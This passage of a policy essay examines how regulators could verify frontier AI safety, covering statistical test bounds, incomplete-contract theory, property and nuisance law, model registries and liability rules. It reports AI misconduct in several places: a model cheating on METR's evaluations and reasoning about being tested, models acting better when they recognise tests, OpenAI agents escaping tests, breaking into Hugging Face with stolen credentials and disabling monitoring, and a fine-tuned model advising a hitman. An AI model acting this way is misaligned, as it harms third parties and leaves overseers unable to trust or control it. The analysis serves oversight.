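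Judge and colleagues' argument still holds for behaviour, but it would be too broad if applied to developers, since auditors can check most of the other claims in the table. They also support regulation by an expert agency with powers to license developers, require disclosures and intervene quickly, along with research into AI designs that people could prove safe. Of these measures, disclosure has made the most progress in law so far.

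### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Without a specification, evaluators have to sample. They run the model many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

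The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, an outsider still cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the volume of use to get the number of incidents. At a million runs a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300 failures a day, though the true number may be zero.

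| Clean tests | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The evaluator needs three million tests without a failure, as many runs as customers make in three days, to bring the bound down to one failure a day. A bound of one failure a year would take about 1.1 billion such tests, or three years' worth of use. Three hundred rude answers a day may be tolerable, but even one break-in a year may be too many.

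The tests must also be independent. If an evaluator runs 100 prompts 100 times each, and the model's failures depend mostly on the prompt, the evidence is closer to 100 tests than to 10,000, and the bound is about 3 per cent.

A test of about 500 prompts gives useful evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones, which include most of the catastrophes that the state laws define. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. A judge might at first think a model is equally likely to do harm in 1 per cent of runs or in 0.5 per cent. After a clean result on a benchmark of 520 prompts, the judge should put the chance of the higher rate at only 7 per cent. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50 per cent to only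 44.

Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, adds that a skilled attack can be as informative as thousands of routine prompts. If an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much information as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. But an attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no information when it fails. To know which kind of attack they have, evaluators would need models already known to be safe, and nobody has such models for rare harms.

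Developers can forecast problems from far fewer tests by extrapolating. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each query a continuous measure of risk, so near misses count as evidence too, and then projects how the risk grows as the number of queries rises. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but a company contesting a fine could argue that the trend would not have continued.

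A failure is much easier to prove than its absence. If one official gets the model to produce instructions for a weapon and another repeats the result, the developer cannot plausibly deny that the model can produce them.

### When tests do not resemble use

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the conditions tested. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two "temperatures", a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Customers using the model at 1.0 could not have relied on a certificate based on the test at 0.7.

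A more serious problem is that a capable model may react to the test itself. METR (2026) tried in June to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The detected rate was higher than for any public model that METR had tested in the same way. The result depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

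| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Repeating the same tests would narrow the intervals but not show which scoring rule is right. A law that applied above 100 hours would cover the model under one rule and exempt it under the others. METR still judged, from other benchmark scores and the general trend, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

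METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. The openness of the cheating somewhat reassured METR, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. But METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. A clean record could then mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. METR says that telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

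This was also not an independent inspection in the legal sense, because OpenAI had to approve METR's post and could have blocked conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported similar evidence earlier, in September 2025, from training meant to stop models from acting covertly. Covert actions fell sharply, but the models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which accounted for at least part of the good behaviour. It is therefore uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

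Regulators have dealt before with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, and investigators could then look for the code responsible. Investigators can also compare an AI model's behaviour in tests and in real use, if they have the logs, but they will not find a line of code that explains a difference, and it can arise without anyone at the developer intending it.

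These findings, which come from particular models under particular tests, show that an evaluator cannot assume a model behaves the same way in use as in testing. They do not show that models usually behave worse in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the state's own advisers, acknowledged the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" a few months before California enacted SB 53.

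### Seeing a breach that no court can establish

An evaluator inside a company may be convinced that a model has deceived its testers but unable to prove it. Economists study this kind of problem in the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s on.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that moves next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for pure coal. There are too many possible impurities to list. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver coal full of it. Both companies can see that the coal is bad, but the plant has no case in court. It has to pay the mine extra for better coal, and if it had foreseen this, it might have built somewhere else.

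The bad coal is observable but not verifiable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to training rewards, which they regard as a kind of incomplete contract between engineers and the model. Lawmakers cannot fully specify what they want from a frontier developer, and the developer cannot fully specify what it wants from the model.

Courts can fill some gaps in the rules. A contract that pays a worker for each box she carries across a room need not mention the vase in her way, because she knows that she will be blamed for breaking it. The duty of reasonable care similarly covers situations that no legislator thought of. But a judge who agrees that developers must not release deceptive models may still lack the evidence to decide whether a particular model is deceptive.

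Suppose a law fines developers for releasing a deceptive model, every case reaches court, and a developer saves $20 million by skipping the work that would prevent deception. Courts find deception in 30 per cent of cases where it occurred and in 20 per cent of cases where it did not. Skipping the work raises the developer's chance of a fine by only 10 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter it. If courts never found deception where there was none, a fine of $67 million would be enough. If the two rates were equal, no fine would deter the developer, because it would be equally likely to pay whether or not it did the work.

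Hart approaches the coal problem by asking who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which he and Grossman called residual control. If the plant buys the mine, it gains that right and can order better coal without proving anything to a judge. Rules modelled on ownership may or may not suit AI, but control can also pass to someone else without a sale. Hart cites a study of venture capital by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that investors often gain control of a start-up when a verifiable measure, such as earnings, falls below a set level, so nobody has to prove that the founder managed badly.

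An AI law could likewise let officials halt a model after an event that they can establish, such as a failed shutdown drill. The Kill Switch Act's triggers include ten deaths, which officials can establish, and a concealed intention, which they cannot. A rule triggered by events will sometimes stop a developer that did nothing wrong.

Rewarding or punishing only what officials can measure can draw effort away from work they can't measure. In a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, a school that pays teachers for test scores gets more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. A large fine for missing log entries could similarly lead a developer to move its best engineers from studying the model to perfecting the logs. This is a reason to be careful with proxy duties, but a weak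 one where the measured task is valuable in itself. For example, isolating a test protects outsiders even if the developer does it only to avoid a fine.

Some economists doubt that unverifiable facts matter so much. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that, in theory, a contract can require both parties to report what they saw and set payments so that neither gains by lying. Real contracts rarely do this, and Hart and Moore replied that such schemes can fail if the parties can renegotiate later. Such a contract would also do little to help the owner of a hacked server, who did not see the test and has no contract with the developer.

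### Which claims better tools can move up

What outsiders can verify depends on technology, which is improving. Better logging would help most in the short run. A company can include in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, and send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour. If anyone later altered an old entry, the fingerprints after it would change and no longer match those the outsider holds. If the company also had a duty to keep the logs, outsiders could check claims about procedures and past runs nearly as easily as they can check that a document exists. They still could not use the logs to detect events that the system never recorded.

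Signed reports from chips would also let an outsider verify the amount of computing and the identity of the model. An official could then compare the fingerprint of the model that evaluators tested with that of the model customers use, instead of guessing from the style of the answers whether they are the same.

Formal guarantees, meaning mathematical proofs that a system meets a specification, already work for some narrow components. A firewall's rules are finite and written down, so software can check them all and prove that no rule lets a message out to an unapproved address. The proof covers commands that no agent has yet tried, provided the firewall runs as designed. This moves a useful part of the hardest claim up the table, because that part now rests on a fact about the hard limit around the agent instead of a prediction about the agent.

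Proofs about the model itself are much further off. Nazeri and colleagues note that formal verification has made significant progress on simpler neural networks, but existing techniques do not readily apply to language models. One obstacle is the number of possible answers. A model that chooses each of 100 word fragments from a list of 100,000 can produce 10^500 answers to a single prompt.

The researchers' method avoids checking every possible answer. The model assigns a probability to each fragment of an answer, so they can calculate the answer's exact probability by multiplying these together. They search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. The true probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is guaranteed to be at least this total, because any harmful answers they missed would add to it. This could help an official prove a breach, but it cannot show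 that a developer has complied.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, makes that search practical. The researchers look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that occurs with harmful answers, and use it to decide where to search. The result can still hold if the pattern is wrong, because the probabilities they add up come from the model itself. Interpretability may eventually also help courts decide whether an agent in a logged run was deceptive or confused, if experts can agree on what the patterns mean. Experts would have to show that they had found every dangerous pattern to certify a model's future behaviour, and no method can yet do that for a frontier model.

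## Where the comparison with property rights holds and where it fails

Nobody can yet prove what an AI model will do, but property owners rarely need that kind of proof. A homeowner does not have to predict what an intruder would do inside the house, because entering it is already wrong. A fence and a lock keep most people out. If they fail, the police can look for the intruder, and the land registry shows who owns the house. The owner can also sue for trespass if someone came in uninvited, or for private nuisance if a neighbour's smoke makes the house unpleasant to live in. Governments can also use barriers, officials and lawsuits to enforce the duties of frontier developers, which raises the question of how much of property law they could borrow.

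The protection of a house rests on four conditions:

- The thing is identified. A map in the registry shows where the plot lies.
- It has a boundary, and other people can see when someone crosses it.
- It has an identified holder, who can give permission or complain.
- A remedy can repair the loss. A court can order the intruder out, and money can replace a broken window.

*Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997) shows the value of a clear boundary. A couple in Wisconsin refused to let a company tow a mobile home across their field. The company towed it across anyway, over snow, and damaged nothing. The state's Supreme Court upheld an award of $1 in compensation and $100,000 in punitive damages. Nobody had to decide whether the crossing was dangerous or what the driver was thinking.

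Tort law protects computers less than land. California's *Intel v. Hamidi* rule requires damage or impairment, so an agent that enters a company's server without permission, reads some files and leaves may commit less of a wrong in tort law than a person who crosses someone's field without permission and does no damage.

Who holds a thing matters most when it changes hands. Hansmann and Kraakman (2001), in *Property, Contract, and Verifiability*, start from the fact that a contract binds only the people who made it, while a property right also binds whoever gets the thing later. If a landlord sells a flat, the tenant can generally hold the new owner to the lease. The new owner did not sign it and needs a way to find out about it, and a judge needs a way to verify what the old landlord agreed to. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this need for proof explains why people can write almost any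 contract but can create only a few kinds of property right.

Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith argued that property law allows only a short list of rights because buyers would otherwise have to spend effort understanding unusual ones. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that an extra kind of right does little harm if nobody uses it, and that contract law works without such a list. Hansmann and Kraakman's account is more useful for AI because it makes the value of a right depend on whether strangers can check it.

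### Consent, compensation or a ban

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed separated the question of who holds an entitlement, such as a right to clean air or a right to pollute, from the question of how courts should protect it. Lawyers often treat the two questions as one.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or damage it if they pay a price a court sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it. The same house can have all three kinds of protection. A private buyer needs the owner's consent, a government that wants to build a road can take the house and pay compensation, and a sale is void if the owner was too drunk to understand it.

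We can apply these rules to the hacking test with the open firewall exception, where the expected harm was $20,000. If the agent is equally likely to attack any of a million servers, each owner bears an expected loss of 2 cents.

A property rule would require the developer to get consent from all million owners. If contacting each owner cost $1, asking would cost $1 million, or fifty times the expected harm, and a single refusal would stop the test. A property rule works well when a developer wants to test an agent on one company's network, since the developer can ask that company, but it cannot work when nobody can identify the people affected until the agent has reached them.

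A liability rule avoids this problem because the developer pays only the owner who is harmed. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court let a cement plant keep emitting dust onto its neighbours' land if it paid them for the permanent loss, which the trial court had put at $185,000. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, so closing it would have done more harm than the dust. But unlike the neighbours, who knew where the dust came from, the owner of a hacked server often does not know whose agent got in.

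Calabresi and Melamed also explained why a thief must face a penalty beyond paying for what he took. Otherwise, anyone could turn an owner's right to refuse a sale into a mere right to be paid. Likewise, a developer that owes only compensation for break-ins can treat that compensation as a running cost of its tests.

A victim whose only loss is the cost of cleaning up probably recovers nothing in tort today. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the developer then holds the entitlement, and the public would have to pay the developer to be more careful. The California Attorney General's lawsuit in effect challenges this allocation. The Attorney General argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

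Inalienability suits harm that money cannot repair. A legislature could forbid a developer to impose a serious risk of mass death, whatever it offered to pay and whoever agreed. But officials would have to recognise the risk before the disaster, and the developer could dispute their forecast. Officials could much more easily enforce a ban on something they can verify, such as connecting a hacking test to the open internet.

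### Keeping people out and governing what they do

*The Private Law Architecture of Intellectual Property* (Smith, 2026) distinguishes two ways of defining a right. Exclusion keeps others away from a thing and leaves its use to the owner. It relies on a rough proxy, such as crossing a fence line, so nobody has to list all the uses it prevents. Governance regulates particular uses more directly, as when neighbours agree not to run machinery at night. Trespass law is largely exclusion, while nuisance law combines the two.

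A network block is a form of exclusion, because it stops every message to an unlisted address whatever the agent is trying to do. A duty not to deceive testers is a form of governance, and someone has to watch and judge the agent's conduct to enforce it.

According to Smith, intellectual property law relies more on governance than land law does. It is hard to keep people from using information, and many people can use it at once without using it up. Copyright is close to a list of activities that need permission, such as copying and performing. A model is similar. Much of its value comes from millions of people using it for purposes the developer never listed, so a regulator who simply blocked access would destroy that value. The regulator has to govern how people use the model and how it responds, and this is where the evidence is weakest.

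In its lawsuit, California tries to govern conduct through public nuisance, a doctrine that protects interests shared by the public and does not require the plaintiff to own land. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe tests to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users outweighs the tests' benefit to society. The complaint describes OpenAI's models as ones that "do not behave predictably", but much of the case rests on the company's choices. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment".

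This is a sensible way to plead the case, because a judge can examine a test environment more easily than an agent's motives. If the state wins, the judge will also need to write an enforceable order. An order to isolate and monitor tests would be more practical than one requiring the agents to behave well.

Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI also alleges public nuisance, alongside negligence and product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Florida calls ChatGPT itself a defective product, so isolating tests better would not settle that case. A judge who found a nuisance there might have to decide what a chatbot may tell its users, which is the most difficult form of governance.

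American courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order requiring paint companies to pay for making old houses safe from lead paint they had promoted. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker, holding that the doctrine did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

### The four conditions applied to AI

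The comparison with property works better for the physical parts of an AI system than for what the system does:

| | Identified thing | Visible boundary | Identified holder | Remedy that repairs the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by serial number and built-in key | Mostly, since others can check location | Usually, from sales records | Yes, by return or replacement |
| Weights | Yes for an exact copy, less so for an altered one | Only if someone monitors the data going out | At first, but not after copies spread | Rarely |
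| Outputs | Yes, once someone has recorded them | Only when someone publishes or acts on them | Often disputed | Sometimes |
| Behaviour | No | No, until it affects someone | Yes, but the holder cannot direct it in detail | Only for harm that money can repair |

Chips meet the conditions because only one person at a time can hold a given chip. If someone steals one, the owner no longer has it and can usually discover the theft soon. The main exception is remote use, since a customer abroad can run a model on a chip that never moves.

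Model weights differ from physical property because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A file's fingerprint can prove that a copy is exact, but if the thief rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4, the fingerprint changes completely, even though the model still works much as before. A court can order the thief to delete the file, but that doesn't remove copies that other people have already made.

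Hansmann and Kraakman's distinction also explains why it is hard to attach conditions to published weights. They give the example of an American painter who wants a share of the price whenever someone resells her painting. She can make the first buyer promise to pay, but in most states she cannot bind later buyers. A developer that publishes weights under a licence forbidding cyberattacks is in much the same position. If copyright does not protect the weights, the licence is mainly a contract, and someone who gets the file from a third party may never have agreed to it.

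Outputs fall in between. A saved answer is easy to identify, and a company can correct a false statement about someone or pay damages for it, but it cannot take back instructions for making a weapon once someone has read them. Ownership is also uncertain because American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

Unlike a field, a model's behaviour has no fixed boundary. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner may ask a model the same question, and whether the answer is acceptable depends on who is asking and why. A model's behaviour also varies with the input and with later training, sometimes in ways that seem unrelated to either. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on examples of insecure computer code. Besides writing insecure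 code, the model advised people who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman.

A developer owns its model but can direct it only loosely, so ownership implies less control than it would for a car. The victims are also unknown in advance, whereas a factory owner can see which houses are downwind. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test and no warning that it might become a target.

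The comparison is more useful from the victim's side. Hugging Face's servers are property, and a login screen marks the boundary. A court can ask whether someone entered without permission without examining how the model works. The comparison holds for break-ins, theft and physical damage, although unauthorised entry may be hard to detect. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and may have looked like authorised users in some of the records. The comparison fails when a model misleads its own testers or encourages a user's delusion, because neither act crosses a boundary around anyone's property.

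### Registering models and agents

A land registry lets strangers find out who holds a plot, and some proposals would do the same for AI. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with a national office. Hadfield says the register would list the computing power and data used in training, the sources of the data, the number of weights, the tests the developer has run, and what the developer knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential. Developers would face penalties for fraud or omissions but would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard.

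Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. Officials could then stop a dangerous model by suspending its registration, and software might check the register each time a customer sent a request. This is the best part of the proposal, because it makes customers do much of the enforcement and reaches foreign developers who want to sell in the country.

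But a suspension depends on buyers, and an agent that its developer is still testing internally has none. A suspension would not have affected the agents that attacked Hugging Face unless the law also forbade the developer to run an unregistered model internally. Hadfield leaves open whether a business's internal use should require registration. The register would also contain only what the developer knew when it filed, so officials would learn of a dangerous capability only after the developer had found it.

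Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration system specifically for AI, and New York and Illinois have since moved partly toward one. Those states will require large developers to file information that identifies the company and gives officials someone to contact, but the filings are not a register of models. To find out which models exist, a state still has to rely mostly on transparency reports, which developers must produce only when they deploy a model.

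Hadfield also proposes a register of AI agents, modelled on the register of companies. A person who wants to sue a company need not track down its shareholders, because the register gives an address for legal papers. An agent's registration would lead to the person or company responsible for it. This should work well when an agent makes a bad contract. It would help less after a break-in, because the culprit could have used an agent registered to someone else.

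Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed filling the gap in standards by having governments license private firms to regulate developers. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. The private regulators would compete to devise the tests, and would keep their licences only if their methods achieved the outcome. This could bring more money and expertise into inspection. But the government would still have to verify the outcome, and neither it nor the private firms have a reliable way to do that for a rare catastrophe.

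### Checking each action before it happens

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), combines a register with a check on each action. It ties every AI system to an identified person or company and attaches a machine-readable mandate.

Suppose a company authorizes a purchasing agent to spend up to $10,000 with approved suppliers. Before the agent places an order, a program called the legal interlock checks the order against this mandate. It then allows the order, refuses it or sends it to the responsible person for a decision. If that person approves, the interlock carries out exactly the action described in the request. For large payments, the parties can require separate approval from two independently run interlocks. If the company withdraws the agent's authority, other participants' systems refuse to deal with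 the agent.

There is already some demand for such a system. Banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, and Blycha and colleagues quote a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley who says that banks have no agreed way to verify an agent or what its customer authorised. A bank can refuse unregistered agents without a new law.

The interlock can check an amount or a supplier's name as reliably as a firewall checks an address. Terms that depend on interpretation go to a "semantic evaluator". If that evaluator is a language model, this part of AULA is a learned safeguard and can make the same kinds of mistakes as any other. The system also records which person approved an action, but it cannot make that person read the request carefully.

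An agent that breaks into a server bypasses any check the server would make of its mandate. AULA could still prevent the attack from the developer's side if the interlock were tamper-proof against the agent and blocked any action outside the practice network. The protection would then come from a hard limit much like the network block, and the register would mainly identify who is responsible. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a determined participant can operate outside the system, and that strangers harmed by an agent would still depend on ordinary tort law.

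They also say that their claims about preventing failures are design claims that still need a formal specification. A simulation comparing AULA with existing controls was under way when they wrote, but it had not yet produced results they could report. For now, AULA is a promising way to control dealings between companies that have agreed to use it, but there is little reason to expect it to do much against an agent that has escaped.

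### Rights that software enforces

*Property Without Law*, by Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, describes how software can make a private agreement bind later owners without help from a court. This requires three components. A shared ledger that is very hard to alter records who owns what. A token on the ledger represents the asset. A smart contract, a program stored on the ledger, carries out the agreed terms automatically.

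An artist who sells digital art as a token can use a smart contract that pays her a percentage of the resale price and carries the same term into the next sale. The contract binds later buyers as a property right would, although American law gives the artist no such right. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital art, offered these royalties, but in 2023 it announced that it would stop enforcing them and let sellers decide whether to pay. The artists' right had seemed automatic, but it depended on the company's policy.

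A frontier developer could use the same technique to license a model. The program might release the decryption key for the weights only to the current holder of a token and only after a monthly payment. It can check the token and the payment, but it cannot detect whether the holder is using the model to write malware. Anyone with a decrypted copy of the weights can also pass it on without transferring the token.

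Automatic enforcement also removes a safeguard that property law has. Bechtold and colleagues note that courts can refuse to enforce a right, or award only damages, when enforcement would block a much better use of the asset. In the early twentieth century, for example, Californian courts declined to enforce some old land restrictions because the neighbourhoods had changed, but a program would have kept enforcing them.

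Lenders that fit cars with a remote switch, and disable the engine when a borrower falls behind, are another example of private enforcement. The switch responds only to the missed payment, so it could disable the engine while the borrower is driving someone to hospital. An AI licence that cut off a hospital's diagnostic model for a late payment would raise the same problem. Code is therefore better suited to rules that need no exceptions, and a law that relies on code should let a judge order the program to stop.

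### Bargaining instead of regulation

A more ambitious use of property would replace some regulation with private rights that people can trade. The argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he discussed a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Suppose the cattle destroy $100 of crops a year and a fence costs $60 a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he builds the fence. If he doesn't have to, the farmer pays for it. The fence gets built either way, provided bargaining costs nothing and both know who holds the right.

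Coase had applied similar reasoning to radio a year earlier, arguing that the US government should sell rights to use frequencies instead of having officials choose who got them. The United States began auctioning licences in 1994. Selling the rights worked partly because a radio transmitter has a location, a frequency and a power level, and the owner of the next frequency can hear when it interferes. Officials still had to define the rights and enforce them.

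A developer and a company that know about each other can bargain in this way over a test. The developer might pay for permission to attack a copy of the company's network, and the two might agree in advance who covers any damage. Cloud providers and customers can also write safety terms into their contracts, and they know their own needs better than a regulator does.

Strangers cannot bargain so easily, as the example of the million server owners with 2 cents each at stake shows. A supporter of private rights could argue that AI agents will soon negotiate for all of them at almost no cost. That would deal with the $1 contact fee but leave two problems. First, each owner's agent would need to know the chance of an escape to set a price, and the developer has most of the relevant evidence and a reason to understate the danger. Second, one owner who held out for a large payment could still block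 the test, even if negotiating were free.

A government could avoid the holdouts by issuing a limited number of tradable permits. The United States did this for sulphur pollution from power stations, which had to fit continuous monitors to their chimneys. A similar market in computing power for training would be possible if officials could measure how much each developer used. But two models trained with the same amount may pose very different risks, and nobody has invented a way to measure risk well enough to trade permits for it directly.

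### Cages, tigers and proxies that people can game

The strongest defence of the comparison is that property law does not depend on watching everything an owner does. A landlord cannot observe a tenant every evening, so the lease imposes proxy duties that reduce the risk of fire, such as keeping smoke alarms working and not barbecuing on the balcony.

Wild animals are a closer parallel. Nobody can specify what a tiger will do, and its keeper can train it only up to a point. Under common law, the keeper is liable for harm that results from the tiger's dangerous nature, even if the cage was a good one. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer inside. The circus pointed out that this elephant was tame, but the English judge still held the circus liable because the law classed elephants as a dangerous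 species, regardless of an individual animal's record.

Species is a good proxy for danger because anyone can tell an elephant from a cow. A training threshold, such as 10^26 operations, could serve the same purpose for AI. A legislature could declare every model above the threshold dangerous and make the developer pay for any break-in by its agents, without requiring victims to prove how the model usually behaved.

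Under the old, milder rule for dogs, an owner who had taken reasonable care was liable only if he knew, or should have known, that the dog was dangerous, often because it had already bitten someone. Even under that rule, a developer would be liable if it kept testing in the same way after its agents had escaped. OpenAI reported many losses of control to California, so it could hardly claim that it didn't know of the danger.

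Legislatures have also limited who may keep such animals. In October 2011 a man in Zanesville, Ohio, released dozens of lions, tigers, bears and other animals from his farm before killing himself, and the police had to shoot most of them. Ohio then required owners to register dangerous animals, implant microchips, meet standards for cages, and carry insurance or post a bond. In 2022 Congress barred most private owners from acquiring big cats. Together these laws use technical limits, official checks and liability, and none requires anyone to predict what a particular animal will do.

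Much of the comparison therefore still holds. Officials can regulate a dangerous thing even if it behaves unpredictably, as long as they can identify it and its keeper. The weakness of relying on a proxy is that people change what they do once it has consequences.

England taxed houses by their windows from 1696 because an inspector could count them from the street without asking about the owner's income. Under the rates of 1747, the owner of a house with ten windows paid sixpence on each, while the owner of a house with nine paid nothing per window. The economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in *The Window Tax* (2015), found that unusually many houses had exactly 9, 14 or 19 windows, just below the points where the rate went up. Owners had bricked up windows or left them out, losing light and air and reducing the government's revenue.

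A developer can respond to a training threshold in the same way. It could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, a tenth below the American threshold, and make up the difference with better data. The model might be just as dangerous, but the law would not cover it. California prevents one such manoeuvre by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the heavier duties by splitting itself in two.

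Some proxies are much harder to game than others. Lawmakers can judge a proxy by whether satisfying it also reduces the danger. A keeper who meets the standard for a tiger's cage has put the tiger behind bars, whatever his motives, and a developer that blocks a test machine's connections has closed real ways for a model to escape. But a developer that stays just under a training threshold, or trains a model to do well on a known safety test, may have changed little except its legal position. Lawmakers can still use a threshold to decide which companies to watch, but they should be wary of treating a model below it as safe.

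Unlike a tiger, an AI agent may also interfere with the proxy itself. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California says in its complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A duty to keep logs does little good if the agent can edit them, so the logs have to be on a separate system that the agent cannot reach, and an inspector has to check that they are.

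Strict liability is harder to evade because it depends on the harm itself and not on a proxy. Even so, a developer could run its riskiest tests through a small subsidiary with too few assets to pay for a disaster. Ohio addresses the same problem with tigers by requiring their owners to have insurance or a bond, and a legislature could require the same of AI developers. Setting the amount would be much harder for AI, because thousands of copies of a model can run at once, while a tiger can attack only the people near it.

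## Which duty suits which instrument

A developer that runs its riskiest tests through a poor subsidiary has made itself judgment-proof, which means that it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. Lawsuits deter such a company too little, and this is one reason to regulate it instead. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four tests for choosing between regulation and liability:

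- Who knows more about the risk, the company or the authorities?
- Could the company pay for all the harm it might do?
- Might it escape a lawsuit?
- What does each method cost to administer?

Regulation here means rules that a company must obey before anyone gets hurt. Inspectors enforce these rules, which may require a hard limit such as a network block. A developer that fears a lawsuit may install such a block even if no rule requires it.

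### The four tests applied to frontier developers

Shavell (1983) explains the test of knowledge in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* with the example of a tree in someone's backyard. The owner knows much better than any official whether it is likely to fall on the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to leave the decision to him and make him pay for any damage. But officials need no special knowledge to ban driving fast past a school, because anyone can see that it is too dangerous.

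Frontier developers are usually in the tree owner's position. They know what their agents can do and which firewall exceptions their engineers have opened, while officials have to ask. This advantage is limited, because developers cannot reliably predict their own models. Some precautions also resemble the speed limit, because nobody has to study a model to see that a hacking test should not have an open internet connection. And a government may know more than any developer about some dangers, such as which groups are trying to build a biological weapon.

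Whether a developer can pay for a harm depends on the harm's size. Any company with $500 million in revenue can pay for a $2 million break-in. But under the state laws a catastrophe starts at $1 billion of property damage, and a developer just over the revenue threshold might well go bankrupt before paying that much. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He therefore takes too little care, and also takes up dangerous activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm.

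Companies escape lawsuits when victims cannot trace the harm, when it appears only years later, or when it is spread so widely that no single victim finds it worth suing. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, or which developer made it. Even when a company traces an attack to a developer's system, the developer can escape liability, because American tort law seldom compensates a company whose only loss is the cost of cleaning up.

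Liability usually costs less to administer than inspection, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. Inspecting every backyard tree, for example, would not be worth the money. But there are few frontier developers and each could do enormous harm, so inspecting them costs little compared with the risk. Lawsuits against them are also expensive, because both sides need experts to explain why a model acted as it did.

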